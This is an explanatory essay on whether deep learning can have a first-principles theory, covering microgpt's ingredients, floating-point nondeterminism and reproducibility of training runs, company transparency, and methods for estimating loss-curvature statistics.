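# Can deep learning have a first-principles theory? The evidence from its explicit ingredients and measurable training

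## What a deep learning system consists of, and the claim about theory

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by training them on examples instead of writing out their rules. An engineer sets up a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and a simple procedure changes those numbers a little at a time until the formula's outputs fit the examples. "Deep" refers to the formula's layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable ones, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. Systems made this way translate, recognise faces and write software. Engineers still find most of their training methods by trial and error, because no general theory lets them predict what a training run will produce.

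*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues, April 2026) argues that such a theory is on its way. Its evidence starts with the fact that the makers of a deep learning system write down its parts and can record every number that arises while it trains. So the obstacle to a theory is not hidden rules. How much this supports the paper's claim depends on exactly what the makers write down.

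### The ingredients, in a file of 200 lines

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* shows all the parts of a deep learning system in a single file of about 200 lines of Python, with no outside libraries. Karpathy, a computer scientist, posted it on 12 February 2026. The program trains a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, which predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Here the texts are first names and the pieces are single letters. After about a minute of training on a laptop, the program prints invented names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

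The architecture is the formula f(x; θ), where x is an input and θ (theta) is the list of parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers. In microgpt, x is the beginning of a name. The formula turns it into 27 scores, one for each letter of the alphabet and one for a marker that stands at both ends of every name, and a standard conversion turns the scores into probabilities. The list θ has 4,192 entries. Of these, 432 describe the 27 symbols, at 16 numbers each, and 256 describe the 16 possible positions in a name. Another 1,024 belong to the attention step, where the network combines information from earlier letters, and 2,048 belong to a step that processes each position on its own. The last 432 convert the result into scores. GPT-2, the older OpenAI model whose design Karpathy follows, had 1.6 billion parameters, and modern language models have hundreds of billions.

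The training set is a list of examples, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}, where yᵢ is the desired output for the input xᵢ. Karpathy's file of names has 32,033 lines, and each line supplies several examples. "Emma" supplies five: the opening marker should lead to "e", "e" to "m", "em" to "m", "emm" to "a", and "emma" to the closing marker. The examples come from the data distribution, P_data, which is the only ingredient that engineers don't write down. For names, it is something like the habits of parents, and nobody has a formula for those.

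The objective, or loss, is a single number L(θ) that measures how badly the network does on the examples. The goal of training is to lower it. For each letter, microgpt takes the probability p that the network gave to the correct next symbol and computes −log p. This value is zero when the network gives the correct symbol all the probability (p = 1), and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program averages these values over the letters of a name. A network that gives all 27 symbols equal probability has a loss of −log(1/27), or about 3.3, which is roughly microgpt's loss at the start of training.

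To lower the loss, the program must determine which way to move each parameter. The gradient, written ∇L, is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter alone increases slightly. Karpathy works through an example with two parameters, a = 2 and b = 3, and the loss L = ab + a, which equals 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by 0.004, so the slope along a is 4. Raising b by the same amount raises L by 0.002, so the slope along b is 2 and the gradient is (4, 2). For a full network, the program finds the slopes by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss through every addition and multiplication that produced it.

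The learning rule is the equation that uses the gradient to update the parameters. In its plainest form, gradient descent, it reads

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where t counts the steps and η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets their size. With η = 0.01 the example moves from a = 2 to 1.96 and from b = 3 to 2.98, and the loss drops from 8 to about 7.80. Then the program computes new slopes and repeats.

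Karpathy notes that plain gradient descent would take a single line of his code, but he uses a common refinement, Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of recent slopes and of their squares, and it sets the step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. The program therefore carries 8,384 extra numbers from one step to the next. The rule is still explicit and fits in under ten lines. Microgpt also departs from the textbook equation by computing each step's slopes from one name instead of the whole training set, so the loss it prints fluctuates, going from 3.37 to 3.42 to 3.18 in the opening steps.

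Before training can start, the engineer still has to set the initialization and the hyperparameters. The initialization is the random draw that gives the parameters their starting values, and microgpt draws each one from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.08. Computers calculate such "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed. *How a GPT Works Line by Line*, an animated guide to the file, shows that Karpathy sets the seed to 42, so the program makes the same draws every time. Large runs on parallel hardware can still fail to repeat exactly. The hyperparameters are the numbers the engineer picks by hand. In microgpt they include a width of 16, a depth of one layer, a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and shrinks steadily towards zero, a batch size of one name per step, and 1,000 steps.

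Over those 1,000 steps the loss falls from about 3.3, equivalent to guessing among 27 equally likely symbols, to about 2.37, equivalent to guessing among about 11. The loss cannot reach zero, because real names that begin with "ann" may stop there or continue with another "a". How low it could go depends on P_data, so calculating the 2.37 without running the program would require knowing something about names as well as about the code.

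Commercial systems differ from this file mostly in size. Karpathy lists trillions of tokens (chunks of text that replace his letters), widths above 10,000, more than 100 layers, and months of training on thousands of processors, and he says none of this changes the core algorithm. But one item he mentions, reinforcement learning, complicates the list of ingredients. Engineers use it late in the making of a chatbot: the model writes answers, something scores them, and the model trains on the outcome. The examples come from the network itself and change as its parameters change, so the dataset is not a fixed list that can be written down beforehand, as the file of names is. The procedure for producing the examples is still explicit, which may be all the argument needs.

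### Slopes, curvature and averages

As training changes the parameters, everything that depends on them changes too, including the loss, the slopes, and the activations (the numbers passed between layers when the network processes an input). Researchers call these changes the training dynamics. For microgpt, the parameters take 1,000 steps through a space of 4,192 dimensions. Theorists often prefer to study gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent approaches as its steps become very small and correspondingly numerous, because it follows the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), which they can analyze with standard tools.

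The gradient gives the slope of the loss at a point. The Hessian, a square table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter, describes how the slopes change as the parameters change. In Karpathy's two-parameter example, the slope along a is b + 1 and the slope along b is a. Each slope grows by 1 for each unit of the other parameter and does not depend on its own parameter, so the table has 0 on the diagonal and 1 in the other two places. The Hessian's eigenvalues measure curvature in particular directions. Here they are +1 and −1, so the loss curves upward when a and b increase together and downward when one increases while the other decreases.

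The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and in this example it is 1. For microgpt, the Hessian has about 17.6 million entries. The sharpness reduces them to one number, which measures how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most.

The loss, the sharpness and the test loss (the average loss on examples the network did not train on) are all aggregate statistics, meaning they summarise many weights or many examples at once. Simon and colleagues expect most of the lawful behaviour in deep learning to appear in quantities like these. They compare this to a gas, where the path of a single molecule is very complicated but pressure, volume and temperature obey a short equation.

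### Where the claim came from

Neuroscientists were among those who noted, before the 2026 paper, that everything in an artificial network can be observed. They can record only a small fraction of the cells behind any complex behaviour, so they naturally wonder what they would do with complete data. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) replied that researchers already have complete data on artificial networks. Researchers know all of a network's connections, the activity of every unit, the rule that trained it and its entire history of training examples, and they can run virtually any experiment they like. Yet Gao and Ganguli wrote that a meaningful understanding of how these networks work "still eludes us".

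Gao and Ganguli also offered a standard for what was missing, taken from the physicist Richard Feynman. By this standard, people understand an equation when they can say something about its solutions without solving it. Physicists, for example, know a great deal about how fluids behave without simulating every flow. In 2015 there were only a few such statements about deep networks. One was that saddle points, not local minima, dominate the course of learning. A saddle point is a place where every slope is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Karpathy's small example has one at a = 0, b = −1.

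*Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2016) listed complete access to a trained network's activity and connections, and the freedom to alter both, among the reasons to use such networks for theoretical work. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) pointed out that machine learning practitioners had largely stopped designing circuits by hand. They instead chose a cost function and a fairly simple starting architecture, and left the rest to optimization.

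*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that the part of a network people write should be easier to understand than the part training produces. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and teachers explain those lines to students every year. The trained network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. The paper explains this difference by compressibility. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, although the game can run in 255,168 ways, but no one has found a short set of rules that plays Go well. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, do not readily shrink below about 100,000 parameters, and people cannot interpret even the shrunken versions.

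Their explanation is that most of what a network learns comes from the world, which is full of particular facts that no principle yields, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. Also in 2019, Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues, in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, named the objective, the learning rule and the architecture as the three components that people design in an artificial network. They urged neuroscientists to look for the same three in the brain. Data is not on the list because it comes from the world, which nobody designs.

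In 2026, Simon and colleagues questioned the view, fairly settled by 2019, that researchers understood the training recipe but not the network it produces. Someone who can read all 200 lines of microgpt still cannot say, without running it, why the loss ends near 2.37 or what it would be at twice the width. By Feynman's standard, that person does not yet understand the recipe either. Simon and colleagues hope to fill this gap between the code and its consequences, and a theory could do so without providing a short description of what a trained network has learned about balloons.

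### The argument of 2026

Laid out in steps, the reasoning of Simon and colleagues runs as follows.

1. The ingredients of a deep learning system are explicit: architecture, data, objective, and a learning rule with its initialization and hyperparameters.
2. The training dynamics are measurable: researchers can record any weight, activation, gradient or loss value, and any statistic computed from them.
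3. What makes training hard to understand is complexity, and this complexity conceals regularities.
4. Therefore a scientific theory of deep learning is possible.

The ingredients of a deep learning system are explicit, as microgpt directly demonstrates. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that although the training set can be inspected, the distribution behind it is unknown and has "defied simple characterization". They are right that nothing about the learning process is hidden, but the final loss also depends on that unknown distribution.

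Deep learning systems can also be measured. Anyone with a copy of microgpt can add a line that prints any of its numbers at any step. Deciding what to print is harder, and storage and cost limit what can be recorded at the scale of commercial models. But no law of nature or limit of instruments hinders these measurements, as one does when neuroscientists try to record a whole brain.

A deep learning system is also clearly complex. Its parameters interact, its equations are nonlinear, it may have billions of dimensions, and small changes in its hyperparameters can matter. "It's not the opacity of the problem. It's the complexity," Kunin says in Imbue's *learning mechanics*, an interview that accompanied the paper. (Imbue is an AI company that funds the work, and Simon is a research fellow there.) Kunin finds it surprising that no theory exists yet, given how much of the system can be observed.

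But the idea that this complexity conceals regularities is a bet, because it does not follow from our being able to inspect the system. A program that scrambles passwords is just as explicit, and a programmer can record every intermediate value, yet its designers try to ensure that nobody can predict the output without running it. Explicit rules and good measurements only make regularities easier to find and test if they exist. Simon and Kunin are fairly open about this. In the Imbue interview, Simon describes the successes so far as "pockets" of organised complexity, and calls it a "hope and belief" that these will widen and link up into something like a comprehensive theory in the next decade or so.

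Most of the 2026 paper consists of reasons for the bet. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and other networks become simpler when their width or depth goes to infinity. A few aggregate statistics follow short empirical laws, theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest, and networks with different designs often end up behaving similarly. This evidence can make the bet look better or worse but cannot settle it in advance, partly because a list of successes leaves out the quantities for which researchers looked for a law and found none. Simon and colleagues concede that most large-scale statistics do not follow a simple general law, or at least do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

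A sympathetic 2026 response on the forum LessWrong, *thoughts on learning mechanics*, points out that deep learning reverses the order of discovery in physics. Physicists usually find the special cases first and the deeper law afterwards, as they found Newton's mechanics long before relativity. In deep learning, researchers knew the lowest-level law from the start and lack everything above it. The writer finds this encouraging, but admits to never having met a satisfying theory of data.

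### What they mean by a theory

People disagree about whether a theory is possible partly because they have different ideas of what one would be. Simon and colleagues call theirs "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics that describe motion, because they see learning as the movement of a model through the space of its parameters. They want it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Several of these qualities are desirable in any theory, but the requirements about where the predictions come from, what they concern and how widely they apply narrow down what would count as one here.

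The predictions should come from first principles, meaning from the ingredients rather than from curves fitted to the results. Theorists may make assumptions about the weights, but they should eventually derive those as well. Neural scaling laws, the best-known regularity in the field, do not yet meet this strict demand. They describe how the test loss of large networks falls as a power of the amount of data, parameters or computation. They are accurate enough for companies to plan by, but their exponents come from fitting curves to completed runs. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no existing framework reliably predicts the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

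The predictions should also be quantitative and concern the average case. Much of the older theory of machine learning proved worst-case bounds, which hold for any data source or any network in a large class. For microgpt, such a bound might limit how far the loss on new names can exceed the loss on training names, whatever the names are like. Guarantees that broad tend to be loose, and deep networks generally do better than the classical ones can explain. An average-case prediction would give the loss a typical run should reach for a given width, learning rate and set of name statistics, and a researcher could check it by running the program with several different seeds.

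The theory should cover the network's training process, hidden activations, final weights and performance, but mostly through aggregate quantities. It would not explain what a particular weight is for. Simon and colleagues leave such questions largely to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what the internal parts of trained networks do. They compare the theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

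Proponents of learning mechanics expect the theory to hold for large, realistic networks and to fail for many small or specially built ones, much as the gas laws fail for a box with a handful of molecules. In the Imbue interview, Simon says that there is very little anyone can say about a network of width ten, but that large language models, with widths around 10,000, are big enough for calculations about infinite width to be informative. Karpathy's network has a width of 16, so learning mechanics would probably be of little use for the system whose ingredients are easiest to read in full.

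## Repeating a training run from its written specification

If the architecture, data, objective, learning rule, initialization and hyperparameters fully specify a deep learning system, anyone who has them should be able to repeat the training and get exactly the same weights. Karpathy's 200-line program does produce the same weights each time on a laptop, because it fixes its random seed and does its arithmetic one operation at a time. Larger systems often don't, even when someone copies every file, sets every seed and uses the same model of chip.

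### Rounding and the order of addition

A repeated training run can differ from the original because a computer's sum can depend on the order of the additions. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Computers store such numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and they round after nearly every operation. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

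In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true sum is zero, but the company got 102 different answers, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Training consists largely of long sums, which engineers usually run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of operations at once. A GPU can split a long sum among many cores and combine their subtotals. Some programs add each subtotal as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on which cores finish first. Others use a fixed order on a given machine, but that order changes with the batch size or the number of GPUs. Software libraries may also time several ways of doing an operation when training starts and use the fastest, which may differ between runs.

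None of this appears in the learning rule, which is defined for exact numbers, where the order of addition makes no difference. Two programs can both implement the rule correctly but round one of the last digits differently, and that difference carries into the next step, where it can grow. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that even a slight change to one weight at the start of a short training run altered 7.0–7.5% of the network's predictions.

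### Seeds compared with hardware and software

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of rounding and similar sources of variation by training an image classifier 16 times with the same data, software and GPU model. They fixed every seed, so the runs shared their initial weights, batch order and every other deliberate random choice. Accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. On pictures of camels it ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, a spread that wide partly because the test set contains few camels.

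Of the 901 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% were unaware or unsure that hardware and software could make repeated runs of the same training specification differ. These differences can be larger than published improvements. One paper reported a gain of 0.8 percentage points over a classifier whose accuracy varied by well over that amount when Pham and colleagues repeated its training.

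Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, compared the two sources of variation by training networks with only the seeds varying, with only the hardware and software effects, and with both. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, the mean accuracies were 76.61%, 76.60% and 76.58%, and the standard deviation across runs was at most 0.10 percentage points. But two runs with different seeds disagreed on 14.89% of the test photographs, and two runs with the same seeds disagreed on 14.68%.

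Rounding alone changed ResNet-50's predictions about as much as a new random seed did. Each of those figures comes from only five runs, and in most of the other networks the seed had the larger effect. Still, Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, also found that every source of variation they isolated made models differ by a similar amount.

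Another experiment by Zhuang and colleagues almost completely isolates the effect of rounding. They used TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, which repeat their calculations exactly. They put all 50,000 training images into a single batch, so each gradient was mathematically the same sum regardless of the order of the images. Networks that received the images in different orders still made different predictions.

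Chance is nearly enough to explain why accuracy stays so steady while so many answers change. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 photographs, so a disagreement rate of 14.89% means that two runs disagree on about 7,400 of them. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either run, their numbers of correct answers would typically differ by about √7,400, or 86 photographs. That is 0.17 percentage points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12 points for each run, close to the measured 0.10. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* makes a similar assumption, that networks err independently on different examples, and shows that it is enough to reproduce the spread of accuracies across repeated runs.

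This helps a theory of aggregate statistics, because an average can be predictable even when individual answers are not. But averages over small groups are less predictable. When Zhuang and colleagues trained a network on photographs of celebrities, its accuracy on older people varied up to 3.3 times as much between runs as its overall accuracy.

### Making every bit repeat

Engineers can remove these differences by specifying the order of operations too. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result on any machine. Most machine learning software has a deterministic mode, but it can be slow. In 2022, Zhuang and colleagues found that it took between 101% and 746% of the normal GPU time, with the worst case on an older GPU. *DASH* (2026)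 reports that deterministic attention reduces speed by up to 37.9%, and recovers part of that loss by rescheduling the work. It also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

Getting the same bits on different kinds of chip requires specifying more details. Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the company Gensyn, did this for a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every sum and whether a × b + c rounds once or twice, since chips differ on this. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default, so the team made every chip replace them with zero. Specifying the seed wasn't enough either, because the same seed produces different "random" numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. The team replaced the usual generators with a formula that depends only on the seed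 and the position of each draw.

They also defined the order of the training text independently of the number of machines, so adding GPUs changes which GPU loads a passage but not the order of the passages. As a result, anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary computer and compare it with the published record, bit for bit. Replaying the whole run on one such computer is not feasible, so the plan is for many volunteers to check separate steps. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training.

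Rhyner and colleagues found a way to make sums repeatable with less computation in networks that train with very short numbers. Each number takes 4 bits, plus a scale that it shares with 31 others. Products of these numbers behave much like whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the available digits. The GPU adds the products in a register with room for 24 binary digits, and in their test data 99.2% of the sums were certain to fit. Their program runs a quick check for this, keeps the fast result if the check succeeds, and otherwise uses slower exact arithmetic.

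With this method, 200 training steps of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips. It increased the time per step by 11.8% to 60.5% for larger inputs and by up to 77.3% for smaller ones. Two hundred steps is a short run, but identical bits at one step guarantee identical inputs to the next. Without the method, using four GPUs instead of two changed the training loss and some of the model's predictions, so the number of GPUs was in effect an unlisted hyperparameter. Repeating the run on two GPUs reproduced it exactly.

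The same issue affects trained models. In the notation f(x; θ), one input and one set of weights give one output. Yet when Thinking Machines sent a language model the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, it got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

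The answers varied because the server processes several people's requests together, and the number in the batch affects the order of the additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also alter a model's answers. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the usual software. Another team later cut the slowdown from about 62% to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), which calls bit-exactness for large models a "tractable engineering problem".

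The usual list of ingredients leaves out some details of the arithmetic, but engineers can write those down too, so rounding doesn't undermine the claim that deep learning is explicit. However, a theory that calculates with exact numbers cannot predict the last digits of a weight, so it has to predict quantities that stay about the same however the computer rounds.

### What open projects publish, and what repeats across seeds

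Several projects publish nearly everything needed to attempt a repeat. OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI), Apertus (from a group of Swiss institutions), Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI) and the community project Marin all release their models' weights, data and training recipes. Donaghy and colleagues point out that someone who followed one of these recipes exactly would still get slightly different weights. Their own release also lets others check the training, because it includes the full dataset, the training code, a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) from every 100 steps and a program for auditing any step.

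Knowing what happens when the seed is changed on purpose is more useful for a theory of average behaviour. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, making ten runs per size with the originals. The seed determined the initial weights and how the training texts were grouped into batches, while the code, hyperparameters and collection of texts stayed the same. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 public checkpoints.

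Average scores on multiple-choice tests were similar across seeds for a given size, but individual answers differed. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. On two science tests, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect the early peak came from untrained models all making the same wrong choice.

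The timing of training was also similar across seeds. For every checkpoint, the authors calculated summary statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five stages. The models with 160 million parameters moved from one stage to the next around steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a spread between seeds of under 2,000 steps for each transition. Other measurements, including how much grammatical information the hidden activations contained, changed in similar ways during training across model sizes.

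In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, the loss suddenly jumped and the test scores dropped. The weight statistics of these runs had departed from the normal sequence of stages well before the scores showed any problem. Stages learned from the three middle sizes were enough to identify the two runs, but only with data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so this was more a diagnosis than a forecast. With only ten runs at the largest size, a good statistical fit mostly means distinguishing those two from the other eight.

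These results favour the kind of theory that Simon and colleagues want. The averages and the timetable depend little on the random seed, so one could try to calculate them without knowing the seed. But at the largest size, two in ten seeds led to a different outcome, so a theory of the typical run would also have to predict how often runs are atypical.

### What leading companies withhold

Outsiders cannot attempt any of this with the most capable models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though stricter criteria may explain some of the fall. Training data and computing power were among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

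The website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three other companies scored zero for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their training data. Companies that publish a model's weights do not necessarily disclose how they made it. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights but scored only 32 and 26 on the index. IBM scored 95, so disclosure is possible for a company.

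California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that the practices and reasoning behind the datasets stay hidden. A summary would also be of little use for repeating a run, which requires the same texts in the same order.

This secrecy limits outsiders' access, but the learning rule is just as explicit whether or not Google publishes it, since Google's engineers have the code and data. Secrecy still weakens the evidence for a theory. Independent researchers can test predictions about repeated runs on models like PolyPythias, which stop at 410 million parameters, but only a few companies can check whether the same patterns hold in their largest systems.

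### The source behind the examples

Full disclosure would still leave the data distribution unknown, but repeating a run doesn't require knowing it. A volunteer who checks a step of Gensyn's model needs the exact passages it trained on, not an explanation of why people wrote them. The list of passages is not enough to predict the loss on new text, however, and disclosure cannot close that gap, because even the company that collected the text cannot specify the process that produced it.

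*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* finds that repeated standard training runs on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, vary noticeably in their test scores but very little in their performance on the distributions from which the test pictures came. One run may beat another on one set of 10,000 pictures and have no advantage on the next 10,000. Performance on the distribution is therefore a steadier quantity for a theory to predict, although researchers can only estimate it from samples.

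### Data that the model writes

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own scored answers, so the data distribution depends on θ and shifts at every step, unlike a fixed P_data.

Rounding can seriously harm training here because engineers usually generate the answers with one program, built for speed, and calculate the gradients with another. The two programs hold the same weights but add numbers in different orders, so they round differently and assign different probabilities to the same text. The standard learning rule assumes that the answers came from the model being trained, but in effect they came from a slightly different one.

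Thinking Machines tested the effects of this mismatch by training a model of about 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. When the team ignored the mismatch, the model's scores collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when they either added a standard correction that reweights the answers or made the two programs agree bit for bit without it. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) obtained the same agreement when the two programs split their work over different numbers of GPUs, again by aligning the order of addition. Although rounding changed many of the image classifiers' answers without changing the average, here it could make training fail, so a theory of reinforcement learning may not always be able to ignore it.

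Reinforcement learning is still as explicit in principle as other training, provided that a program does the scoring. Its data depend on the run, but so do the gradients in every other kind of training. With the seeds and the arithmetic fixed, the starting weights determine the first answers, those answers determine the first update, and so on to the end of the run. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes software that already repeats such training exactly.

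When people do the scoring, or when the model learns by using live websites, part of the procedure lies outside the code, and nobody can write it down in advance. The engineers can log every score and replay that one run from the log. But if they change the learning rate, the model will write different answers, and the log has no scores for those.

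## Recording what happens inside a training run

The complete record that Simon and colleagues have in mind is easy to make for microgpt. Python stores each of the 4,192 parameters in 8 bytes, so saving them all at each of the 1,000 training steps takes about 34 megabytes. For larger networks, storage becomes an obstacle. Some of the quantities theorists care about also aren't stored in memory, so researchers have to estimate them. In a few cases, researchers haven't agreed on what to measure.

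### Exact values and the cost of storing them

A programmer can pause a run at any step and copy the weights, the activations for any input, and the loss and gradient for any batch. These values are exact apart from rounding, but the loss and gradient are only for that batch. For example, microgpt computes its loss at each step from a single name, so that loss only roughly estimates the average over the whole file.

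The table shows how much storage the recordings need for a language model with one billion parameters that trains for 100,000 steps. The assumed sizes are 2 bytes for each weight, slope and activation, and 4 bytes for the loss and each Hessian entry. Each step is assumed to process a million tokens. The model has 16 layers of width 2,048, and the only activations counted are each layer's outputs.

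| Quantity | One step | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the batch | 4 bytes | 400 kilobytes |
| Weights | 2 gigabytes | 200 terabytes |
| Gradient | 2 gigabytes | 200 terabytes |
| Activations | 66 gigabytes | 6,600 terabytes |
| Hessian | 4 exabytes (4 million terabytes) | 400,000 exabytes |

Researchers don't need to store all of this, because they can recompute the activations and the gradient from the weights and the batch. If the arithmetic repeats exactly, as it does for the model that Donaghy and colleagues released, researchers can also recompute the weights between two checkpoints by replaying the steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, as in that release, the weights in the table would need 2 terabytes instead of 200. A replay also requires Adam's running averages, which would raise the total to at least 6 terabytes. Most projects can't replay their runs exactly, so they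 lose whatever happened between checkpoints.

The Hessian has a row and a column for each parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries. Storing it for a single step would take 20,000 times as much space as storing the weights from the entire run. Because the matrix is symmetric, only half of it needs to be saved, but that half would still take 2 exabytes.

### Finding the sharpness without the Hessian

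Researchers can find the sharpness, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, without ever writing the table down. They need only a way to multiply the Hessian H by a vector v, which is a list of numbers that gives a direction in parameter space. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, so two gradients are enough to approximate it:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ)] / ε

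where ε is a small number. In Karpathy's example, L = ab + a, the gradient at a = 2 and b = 3 is (4, 2). A move of 0.001 along v = (1, 0) changes a to 2.001 and the gradient to (4, 2.001). The difference divided by 0.001 is (0, 1), which is the first column of the Hessian. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses an exact version of this calculation, which runs backpropagation a second time through the gradient itself. For the billion-parameter model, each vector takes 4 gigabytes at 4 bytes per entry.

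Power iteration is the simplest way to get an eigenvalue from these products. The researcher starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. If the largest eigenvalue is 10 and the next is 5, each multiplication doubles the ratio of the vector's component along the sharpest direction to its component along the next, so the sharpest direction soon dominates. The factor by which H then stretches the vector is the largest eigenvalue. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* uses this method.

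Power iteration can be slow when the top eigenvalues are close together, and it fails on Karpathy's example. There the eigenvalues are +1 and −1, which are equal in size, so the vector flips between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever. The Lanczos method avoids this by keeping information from the earlier vectors:

1. Start with a random vector q₁ of length 1 and compute Hq₁.
2. Record how much of Hq₁ lies along q₁ (call it α₁) and subtract that part.
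3. Record the length of what remains (β₁), and rescale the remainder to length 1 to get q₂, which is perpendicular to q₁.
4. Compute Hq₂, subtract the parts along q₁ and q₂, and continue in the same way.
5. After k rounds, build a small k × k table with the α values on its diagonal and the β values on either side of it, and compute its largest eigenvalue by ordinary methods.

The small table describes how H acts within the directions tried so far, and its largest eigenvalue is usually close to the true sharpness even when k is far smaller than the number of parameters. Starting from (1, 0) in Karpathy's example, two rounds give α₁ = 0, β₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, which reproduces the whole Hessian and both its eigenvalues. For a model with a billion parameters, 50 rounds would replace the Hessian's 10¹⁸ entries with a table of 2,500, most of them zero.

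Random vectors can also give the average curvature. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* fills each vector v with +1s and −1s at random and averages v·Hv over the vectors, which estimates the sum of the Hessian's diagonal. In Karpathy's example, (1, 1) gives 2 and (1, −1) gives −2, so the average is 0, which matches the sum because the diagonal entries are all 0.

### Curvature in language models

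Researchers have mostly used these methods on small networks. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical size in earlier studies at about 10 million parameters. Power iteration and Lanczos can take hundreds of iterations and sometimes fail to converge. The fast attention programs used to train language models also usually lack code for second derivatives.

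*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) computed the true sharpness for the checkpoints of a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to check an estimate that requires less computation and is based on disturbing the weights. The two followed each other closely through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The paper calls computing all the eigenvalues infeasible for a model with billions of parameters.

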